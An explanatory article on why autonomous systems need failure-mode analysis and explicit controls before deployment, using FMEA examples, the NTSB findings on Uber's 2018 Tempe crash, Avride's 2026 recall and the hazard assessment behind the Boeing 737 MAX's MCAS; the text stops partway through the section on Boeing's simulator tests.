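# Why autonomous systems need explicit controls and failure-mode analysis before deployment

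## What explicit controls and failure-mode analysis are

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person controlling it. Some, such as the driverless trains on London's Docklands Light Railway, have been in service for decades. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the railway's surroundings are orderly, because barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system governs the traffic. Driverless taxis, drones and robots that share a factory floor with people work in less controlled surroundings. They have to interpret streets and rooms that were not designed for them, and they mostly do this with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

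Safety engineers want the makers of an autonomous system to produce a failure-mode analysis before release, a written account of how each part can go wrong and what would follow. They also want explicit controls, which are limits, checks, fallbacks or human steps that designers specify in advance to prevent or contain a hazard. Both practices come from older industries, and advocates usually cite commercial aviation as evidence that they work. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study of learned components in physical systems, puts the fatality risk of jet travel in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. The figure also reflects pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation, so it is only indirect evidence for the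 value of analysis before release.

### The argument

The case for doing this work before release, instead of after the first accidents, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Learned components make errors that their makers did not specify and often did not foresee.
2. In a machine that acts on the physical world, some of those errors cause serious harm.
3. Testing samples only some of the situations that the machine will meet.
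4. Therefore the makers should identify the hazards, design controls for them and test those controls before release.

The National Academies describe an unforeseen error in which an image classifier meant to tell bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Testing can't cover every input, because a car's computer receives camera images and laser-scanner readings in more combinations than anyone could collect, and many of the dangerous ones are rare.

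The conclusion also assumes that people who think through failures will find dangers that test driving misses, and that the harm they prevent outweighs the good the machine would have done during the delay. According to the Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety*, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee that analysts find every hazard, so relying on analysis is open to the same objection as relying on tests. But once engineers have listed a rare failure, they can stage it deliberately, while test drivers would have to wait for it to happen. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how safe the machine already is, which can only be settled by evidence about that particular machine.

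### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from a car |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances | The car travels at 110 km/h ten metres behind a lorry. |
| Failure mode | A particular way in which a part or function can go wrong | A wheel-speed sensor sticks at its last value. |
| Explicit control | A limit, check, fallback or human step that designers specify in advance to prevent or contain a hazard | Software caps the speed at 50 km/h while dirt covers the front camera. |
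| Validation | Gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for its real use, beyond meeting its specification | Engineers try a lane-keeping system on worn and repainted roads, although its specification mentions only clear markings. |
| Fault injection | Deliberately introducing errors to see whether the system detects and survives them | A technician cuts the signal from one wheel-speed sensor on a test track and watches whether the car still stops in a straight line. |
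| Operational design domain | The roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work | A motorway system works only on divided roads, in daylight and in dry weather. |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The maker claims that the car stops for pedestrians, splits this into claims about detection and braking, and attaches test results to each. |

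A hazard causes harm only when a further event occurs. A car that follows a lorry too closely will usually arrive intact, but it may crash if the lorry brakes. Engineers concentrate on the hazard because they can design the car to keep its distance but cannot control the lorry. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and the National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. Engineering alone cannot determine that level, which differs from one use to another and is set partly by companies, regulators and the public.

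Verification complements validation by checking whether the system meets its specification. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the specification is wrong or incomplete.

An operational design domain protects people only if the car can recognise when it has left the domain. The National Academies note that a car that uses a camera and a learned classifier to detect fog will sometimes make mistakes, and so will sometimes drive in conditions its designers never intended.

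Outsiders can inspect a safety case's argument and challenge it claim by claim, but much of the reasoning is informal. According to *Safety*, critics worry that evaluators will accept the evidence presented without asking which hazards are missing, or will mistake the document for a proof.

All of these terms depend on who is driving. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. An automated driving system does all of the driving within its operational design domain. When it cannot or should not continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder.

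### One row of an FMEA

The best-known form of failure-mode analysis is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, a name that goes back to a US military standard of 1949. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, applied it to an ordinary car's brakes for the US road-safety agency, NHTSA. The method starts from the parts and works upwards. Analysts list each function, the ways it can fail, the effects of each failure with a rating for severity, and the possible causes. They then rate how likely each cause is, note the controls that would prevent or reveal it, and rate how likely those controls are to catch it. The customary scales run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, so a high detection rating marks a failure that is hard to notice. Multiplying the ratings gives the risk priority number:

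risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

Suppose that the sensor measuring hydraulic pressure in the brakes reads zero while the driver is braking. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Effect | Control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake-pressure sensor reads zero | The brake computer misjudges the pressure and may command the wrong braking force | Electrical self-test | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
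| Brake-pressure sensor reads zero | As above | Self-test and plausibility check | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

Checking that the signal is within its permitted range would not catch this failure, because zero is a normal reading when the driver's foot is off the pedal. A plausibility check compares the reading with other signals. If the pedal is down and the wheels are slowing, the pressure cannot be zero, so the computer treats the sensor as faulty. The check halves the risk priority number by making the failure easier to detect. Severity stays at 9 because an undetected wrong reading is as dangerous as before, and occurrence stays at 2 because the sensor is just as likely to fail.

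Detecting a fault is useful only if the system then responds safely. For a dangerous fault in this sensor, Becker and colleagues require the car to switch off its antilock and stability functions and show an amber warning, which leaves the driver with plain hydraulic brakes. They typically allow 150 to 250 milliseconds for such a response, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels four to seven metres. Engineers can test the control by fault injection, holding the signal at zero during a stop and timing the response.

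Analysing a whole system takes many such rows. Becker and colleagues found 86 failure modes and 195 potential faults in and around the brakes. The pressure sensor alone had 2 failure modes and 19 potential faults, and they wrote 8 safety requirements for it. They did not rate occurrence or detection because they were analysing a concept and had no data from a finished design.

The ratings are also more subjective than they look. On a related scale, two of the analysts never agreed on how well a driver could control a car that accelerates on its own in fast, heavy traffic. Because the ratings are multiplied, a nuisance with severity 2, occurrence 9 and detection 4 scores 72, the same as the dead brake sensor, so a team that ranks faults by product alone can spend its time on the wrong one. A team that wants only the paperwork can also fill the table with hazards it has already dealt with,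 an abuse that *Safety* calls checkbox compliance.

### What changes when a part is learned

The brake sensor's specification is that a given pressure should produce a given voltage, and any departure is a fault. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels amount to a pedestrian, so engineers train a pedestrian detector on examples instead. According to the National Academies, those examples are the detector's specification, but an incomplete one. Safety then depends on the assumption that the detector responds sensibly to inputs that lie between its examples.

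Defects in the data therefore become defects in the component. The data may include no images of snow, or labellers may draw a box in the wrong place. Training usually minimises the average error, so even with clean data, a component can do well on common cases and badly on rare ones. If the rare cases later become more frequent, because the car moves to another city or the season changes, the error rate rises even though the component has not changed.

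The effects of a repair are also harder to predict in a learned component than in a written rule. A programmer who corrects a rule can usually show which lines changed and work out what they affect. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout a network, and the same numbers affect its response to many different inputs. A version that has learnt to recognise a new type of scooter may therefore respond differently to a child in a raincoat, so engineers cannot assume that test results for the old version apply to the new one. They still have to retrain the component, because new objects keep appearing on the roads. For this reason, the National Academies ask makers to continually detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain.

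The largest change is that a system can cause harm when nothing in it has broken. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses malfunctions that make the car depart from it. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), added a companion standard, ISO 21448, for functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in what a system can do that can cause harm without any malfunction. An insufficiency may lie in the specification, as when nobody thought to include an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. It causes harm only when a particular feature of the situation, called a triggering condition, exposes it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency-braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, even though the camera, computer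 and brakes may all be in working order.

ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. Another of its examples is a motorway driver-assistance system with a camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs when the system steers wrongly, the driver is not paying attention and the camera fails to detect this, all within moments. Analysts who examined the steering and the camera separately could miss the combination. ISO published the standard in June 2022 and now lists it for revision.

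Experts disagree somewhat about how far the older methods can be extended to autonomous systems. McDermid and colleagues argue that established safety principles still apply but need to be supplemented, and their process extends FMEA to errors such as missed objects. They concede that neither their approach nor the published standards specify precisely how much evidence is enough. The National Academies go further and find that current machine-learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. They compare the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common requirement of no more than one error in a billion, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap by themselves. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper on single photographs, while a moving car receives many images of the same pedestrian and not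 every mistake causes a collision. Still, an error rate of 3 in 100 is thirty million times the required maximum, and these differences do not obviously account for a gap that large.

Some controls cannot be fully tested before release. One is the runtime monitor, a separate check that watches a learned component in operation and triggers a fallback when, for instance, an object looks unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can test the monitor on unfamiliar objects that they have held back, but they have to assume that those objects resemble the ones the machine will later meet on the streets. The National Academies state that nobody can check this assumption before deployment, so makers have to keep collecting evidence once the machine is in use.

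### Safety and reliability

Even if learned components keep making mistakes, a machine built with them isn't necessarily unsafe, because safety is different from reliability. Reliability is how consistently a part does what its specification requires. Safety is the avoidance of harm, and it is a property of the whole system in its surroundings.

*Safety* uses the engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure makes the tank safer, even if its walls are thin. Car brakes follow the same logic. Becker and colleagues describe how most light vehicles have at least two separate hydraulic circuits, so that if one leaks, the other can still stop the car.

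Reliable parts can also make an unsafe system. ISO gives the example of a parking brake that engages while the automated driving function is active. Each function may work exactly as specified, but the combination is dangerous, so making the parking brake more reliable would not help.

For learned components, the National Academies suggest adding sensors such as radar and laser scanners that work well when camera-based recognition fails, or having the component report its own uncertainty so that the car can slow down when uncertainty is high. If two detectors each miss 3 objects in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object 9 times in 10,000. Six such detectors would all miss the same object less than once in a billion. But misses on the road are often related. Fog degrades cameras and laser scanners together, and two networks trained on the same images may both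 fail on the same unfamiliar object. An engineer who relies on a second detector therefore has to show, by analysis and fault injection, that it still works in the conditions where the first one fails.

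## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, still in development, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car behaved as designed, so the failure was a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction.

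### The last six seconds

The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on a dry, lit road with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). The car was in the right-hand lane. The pedestrian was walking across the road from the median on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. She was about 107 metres ahead when the radar first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
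|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
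| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The software predicted where an object would go from its goal, which depended on its label, and its tracking history (its earlier positions). A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history and treated it as new, with no known speed or direction.

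For about four seconds, the system therefore switched between two wrong predictions. Just after a change of label, it predicted that the pedestrian would stand still. Once a label had lasted long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane like a car or a cyclist. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the direction in which she was walking.

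A correct label would have helped but wasn't essential, because her successive positions showed something moving sideways at walking pace towards the car's lane. The label "pedestrian" would not have been enough by itself, because the software gave pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could project a pedestrian's path from observed movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

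### Action suppression

By the time the system recognised the emergency, the pedestrian was about 22 metres away. Uber had designed a procedure for such moments called action suppression. It worked as follows:

1. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity, or a jerk greater than 5 m/s³. Jerk is how quickly the braking builds up.
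2. On detecting an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second. In that time it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator that this had begun.
3. If the hazard was still there after one second, and braking within the two limits would avoid a collision, the system braked up to those limits.
4. If braking within the limits would not avoid a collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

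Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid something that wasn't there. The concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB did not attribute these collisions to false alarms.

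But the procedure's definition of an emergency created a flaw. An emergency was a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve. After a second without braking, the car would be closer to the obstacle and need to brake even harder. The third step could therefore apply only if the obstacle had moved away or the first assessment had been wrong. In a real emergency that persisted, the car would always reach the fourth step and never brake hard.

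The operator was supposed to cover this gap. Uber expected her to notice the danger without help and intervene only if a collision was imminent. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

Removing the one-second delay would have achieved little if the jerk limit had stayed at 5 m/s³. At that limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car that began braking at once, within both limits, would still have hit the pedestrian at 32 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the 20 m/s³ jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 to 24 mph.

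### Safeguards that Uber removed or lacked

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that warned of collisions and braked automatically, including for pedestrians. The car switched this system off whenever Uber's own driving system was on. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake computer had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

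Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In 17 of them, the system avoided the collision because braking delayed the car long enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Braking may therefore prevent a collision even when a car cannot stop in time, a benefit that Uber's rule against braking hard to soften an impact did not account for.

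Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives the claim more support. Thatcham sent a dummy with a bicycle across a closed course in front of the same model at the same speed, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

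Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. That operator had more to do, and no colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to phone use.

The division had no formal safety plan, no safety department and nobody whose sole job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. So no specialist was responsible for assessing what would happen if Volvo's braking, the second operator and hard emergency braking were all missing at once.

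### The operator

The operator had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB found from the cabin video that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes (34 percent) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

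In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and ended with about one second left. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop.

Uber could have discovered this behaviour earlier, because every car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 those reviews found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

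### What a hazard analysis would have exposed

The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risks of its system's limitations. The table below presents the findings as entries in a hazard analysis, with the evidence Uber had before the crash.

| What could go wrong | Effect | Evidence before the crash | Control and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | The software does not expect her to enter the car's lane | Operators regularly met such pedestrians | Make crossing a possible goal anywhere; pull a dummy across a closed track |
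| An object's label keeps changing | The software loses its direction and speed | The design itself | Keep earlier positions; switch labels in recorded data and check the predicted path |
| A real emergency occurs | The car does not brake for one second | The design itself | Brake and alert the operator at once; stage emergencies on a closed track |
| The car cannot avoid a collision | It hits the person at nearly full speed | The design itself | Brake hard anyway; measure impact speeds in simulation |
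| The operator looks away | Nobody brakes | Uber had found 18 operators using phones | Warn the operator in real time; add a second operator; measure how often operators look away |

The first line would have been easy to write, because Uber's own training course included jaywalking pedestrians, represented by motorised dummies. The company had identified the hazard and prepared its operators for it, but had not given the software any equivalent preparation. The hazard was also apparent on the route, where the median at the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath leading to the road, despite signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there.

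The second line could have led to an easy fault-injection test. Engineers could have taken a recording of someone crossing the road, changed the label every few tenths of a second, and checked whether the predicted path still crossed the car's lane. They would not have needed to know which objects the classifier would confuse in practice.

These lines are easier to write after a crash than before one, and Uber's driving record contained little warning. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car, and a test car had been the striking vehicle in only two. The ten-year crash history for that part of the road listed no injured pedestrians. The test driving had covered many ordinary trips without revealing a dangerous rule that was visible in the design.

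The team could also have missed the danger in an analysis if it had filled in the table carelessly. For each of the first four lines, it could have entered "the operator takes over" as the control. Suppose it rated a failure 10 for severity and 3 for occurrence, but only 2 for detection because it expected the operator to catch nearly every case. The risk priority number would be 60. If operators often look away, a detection rating of 9 is more realistic, and the number rises to 270. The same correction applies to all four lines because they depend on the same person. The fifth line is therefore the most important, and the team could have rated it properly only by watching operators.

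### Probable cause

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

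The operator's failure and Uber's decisions were all causes of the crash, and her failure was not more of a cause just because she could have prevented it. There is a good case for putting her first, since she knew that Uber prohibited phones, watching the road was her main task, and an attentive person would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the same reasoning applies to Uber's decisions. Leaving Volvo's braking on would probably have prevented the death or made it less likely, and a different way of predicting paths might have done the same.

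The investigators wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which a large body of research supports. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the event "a crash that was predictable and avoidable" and suggested that the operator had relaxed partly because 73 earlier trips had been uneventful. If inattention is predictable, a company that relies on an operator's attention has to plan for lapses.

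The contributing factors are more useful than the probable cause for preventing the next crash. Replacing this operator with a more diligent one would not have changed the software, the disabled brakes or the unreviewed recordings. The board's recommendations reflect this, since all six went to Uber, regulators and an association of state officials. The NTSB's reports do not assign fault or blame, so the order of causes is not a finding of legal responsibility.

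### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then, it had made changes that matched nearly every line of the table above:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Uber abolished action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard to lessen an impact.
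- Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on.
- Two operators rode in each car, and a camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.
- A new safety department, led by people with experience in safety management, took over operator training and operational safety.

Uber resolved the radar conflict fairly simply, by changing the frequency of its own radars and agreeing with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority. The companies removed these obstacles within nine months, which suggests that Uber could have done so before testing at 45 mph. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, some of the technical changes were already planned when the crash happened, so Uber's engineers had recognised at least some of the system's limitations.

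Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking in time to prevent the collision. This was Uber's own simulation of a crash that its engineers had studied closely, so it is weak evidence about other situations. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. This does not show whether the car could have driven at 45 mph without braking for nonexistent hazards.

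### Supervised testing in 2026

Many cars now operate without anyone in the driver's seat. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed crashes that companies reported to NHTSA. Among cars and other light vehicles, the share of crashes with no safety driver aboard rose from 5 percent in the second half of 2021 to 89 percent in the first half of 2025. Espeland links the growing number of driverless crashes to increased automated mileage. The figures cannot show whether supervised cars are safer.

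Avride, whose cars carry passengers for Uber's ride-hailing service in Dallas, still had operators in the driver's seat when NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May 2026. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with an operator aboard and the automated driving system in control. Videos showed cars changing lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failing to slow for stopped or slow vehicles, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report of an Avride car colliding with a heavy truck while changing lanes in clear weather, within the car's operational design domain.

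In August 2026, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), states that the system could veer or merge into an adjacent lane without yielding to a vehicle there or keeping a safe distance. This could happen with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. In Tempe, by contrast, an attentive operator would have had time to act, but the operator was looking down. A human supervisor works as a control only if the person is watching and the machine's errors develop slowly enough to correct.

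The recall report also states that the system could make these inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence", so having the component report its uncertainty, as the National Academies suggest, might not have helped. Avride instead added fixed constraints. Between January and April 2026 it restricted sideways manoeuvres and which lanes the car could enter, and blocked lane changes when the system identified a possible conflict. An update in July added a collision warning for the operator. A hazard analysis can produce explicit controls like these before release, but Avride added at least some of them after crashes on public roads.

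Operators may have prevented many collisions, so the evidence does not show that supervision is useless. Koetsier (2026) reports in *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of* that Avride has completed more than 100,000 commercial rides in Dallas and over 2 million autonomous miles. Avride reviewed its records of near misses and disengagements, but the recall report gives no totals for either, so it can't be used to calculate what share of dangerous errors the operators caught. The number of failures is also uncertain, because Avride's chronology gives 21 incidents under investigation, while NHTSA's opening document gives 16 crashes.

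The recall covers only sideways manoeuvres. NHTSA's investigation also covers cars that did not slow for vehicles ahead or that hit stationary objects, but the recall report describes no remedy for those failures. In early December 2026, The Machine Record, an online register of incidents involving automated machines, listed no steps in the case after the recall.

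## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. MCAS was conventional software, with rules written by programmers rather than learned from data. Unlike Uber, Boeing carried out a formal hazard assessment before release. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, accepted the assessment, but it did not identify this kind of accident.

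### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines are larger and sit further forward than those of earlier 737s. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) explains that in wind-tunnel tests, the nose tended to rise further when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The tendency broke a US rule on how the force a pilot feels on the controls must change during a manoeuvre. Boeing could not solve the problem by reshaping the aircraft, so it added MCAS. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), the final report on the first crash by Indonesia's transport-safety committee, says that Boeing also added MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like the previous model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

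MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots can raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the stabiliser's rear edge. They can also tilt the whole stabiliser with switches on the control wheel. This is called trimming, and it relieves the force they would otherwise have to keep applying to the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, pulling on the column cannot keep the nose up.

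MCAS worked as follows:

1. It was active only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were retracted.
2. It compared the angle of attack, as measured by one of the aircraft's two sensors, with a threshold that depended on speed.
3. If the angle was above the threshold, it trimmed the nose down.
4. When the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
5. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

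With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the fourth step never happened and the fifth could repeat indefinitely, because the pilots' natural correction also reset MCAS, allowing it to activate again. Suppose each activation tilts the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilots undo only 2 degrees. After five rounds, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and limited each activation to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 it extended the function to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. KNKT's figures imply that MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a 0.6-degree movement took just over two seconds and a 2.5-degree movement took more than nine. How quickly the pilots intervened therefore mattered much more under the new limit.

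### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees too high, probably because a repair company had miscalibrated it. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began vibrating to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS started again. It activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered most of these movements and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Near the end, the force on the column reached 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms), and the crew could not hold altitude. All 189 people aboard died.

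A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. After a third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving, they switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely. The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings to an engineer but did not mention the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches, so the maintenance staff had an incomplete account of the fault.

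After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser: hold the column firmly, set the cutout switches and trim by hand. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one's. The crew set the cutout switches after two MCAS activations, but the stabiliser was still well out of position. Hampton and Daniels explain that at the aircraft's speed, the air pressed on the stabiliser too hard for anyone to turn the hand wheel. The flight data suggest that the crew then restored the electric trim. They briefly tried to raise the nose twice, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down for the last time. All 157 people aboard died.

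Investigators disagree about how much the pilots' actions mattered. Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to MCAS, but the NTSB (2023) objected that the report gave too little attention to human performance. Hampton and Daniels describe a US crew who recreated the Ethiopian emergency in a simulator. The crew recovered, but only by using a technique missing from the MAX manual.

### How Boeing classified the hazard

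Boeing began with a functional hazard assessment, which starts from a system's functions rather than from its parts, as an FMEA would. Analysts ask what would happen if a function stopped or acted when it should not, and they classify each such failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly engineers must analyse it.

In late 2012, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, meaning that it might reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. Hampton and Daniels report that this classification allowed the failure to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate that a single device can usually meet, so Boeing could rely on one sensor even though the aircraft carried two. According to KNKT, the classification also meant that Boeing did not have to examine the failure with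 an FMEA or a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

In a fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours would happen about once every six weeks. That rate is tolerable only if pilots cope with the failure almost every time. Boeing assumed that they would and, following FAA guidance, that they would respond within three seconds. The flight recorders make it possible to compare these assumptions with what the crews did.

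| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots respond within three seconds | The captain of flight 610 pulled the column within two seconds, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had run for 10 seconds |
| Pilots promptly trim away the force on the column | Both accident crews left some of the nose-down trim in place |
| Pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure from memory | The crew of flight 610 never did; the crew of the evening before took 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem |
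| Pilots can hold the aircraft level with the column alone | The crew of flight 610 lost altitude despite a pull of 103 pounds |

Boeing had evidence against these assumptions before it released the aircraft. Hampton and Daniels cite a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic.

When Boeing increased MCAS's authority, it kept the failure classified as major, reasoning that the high-speed case was more dangerous and had barely changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about how Boeing tested the new 2.5-degree limit. One chapter gives Boeing's account that pilots evaluated the full low-speed movement in a simulator and rated it minor, but the analysis concludes that no test reached that limit. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and decided that several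 were no worse than one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each activation before the next.

### What the simulator tests left out

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) describes how Boeing tested pilots' responses to MCAS. Boeing made the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it. The test pilots felt the column grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turning and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this movement in a real aircraft.

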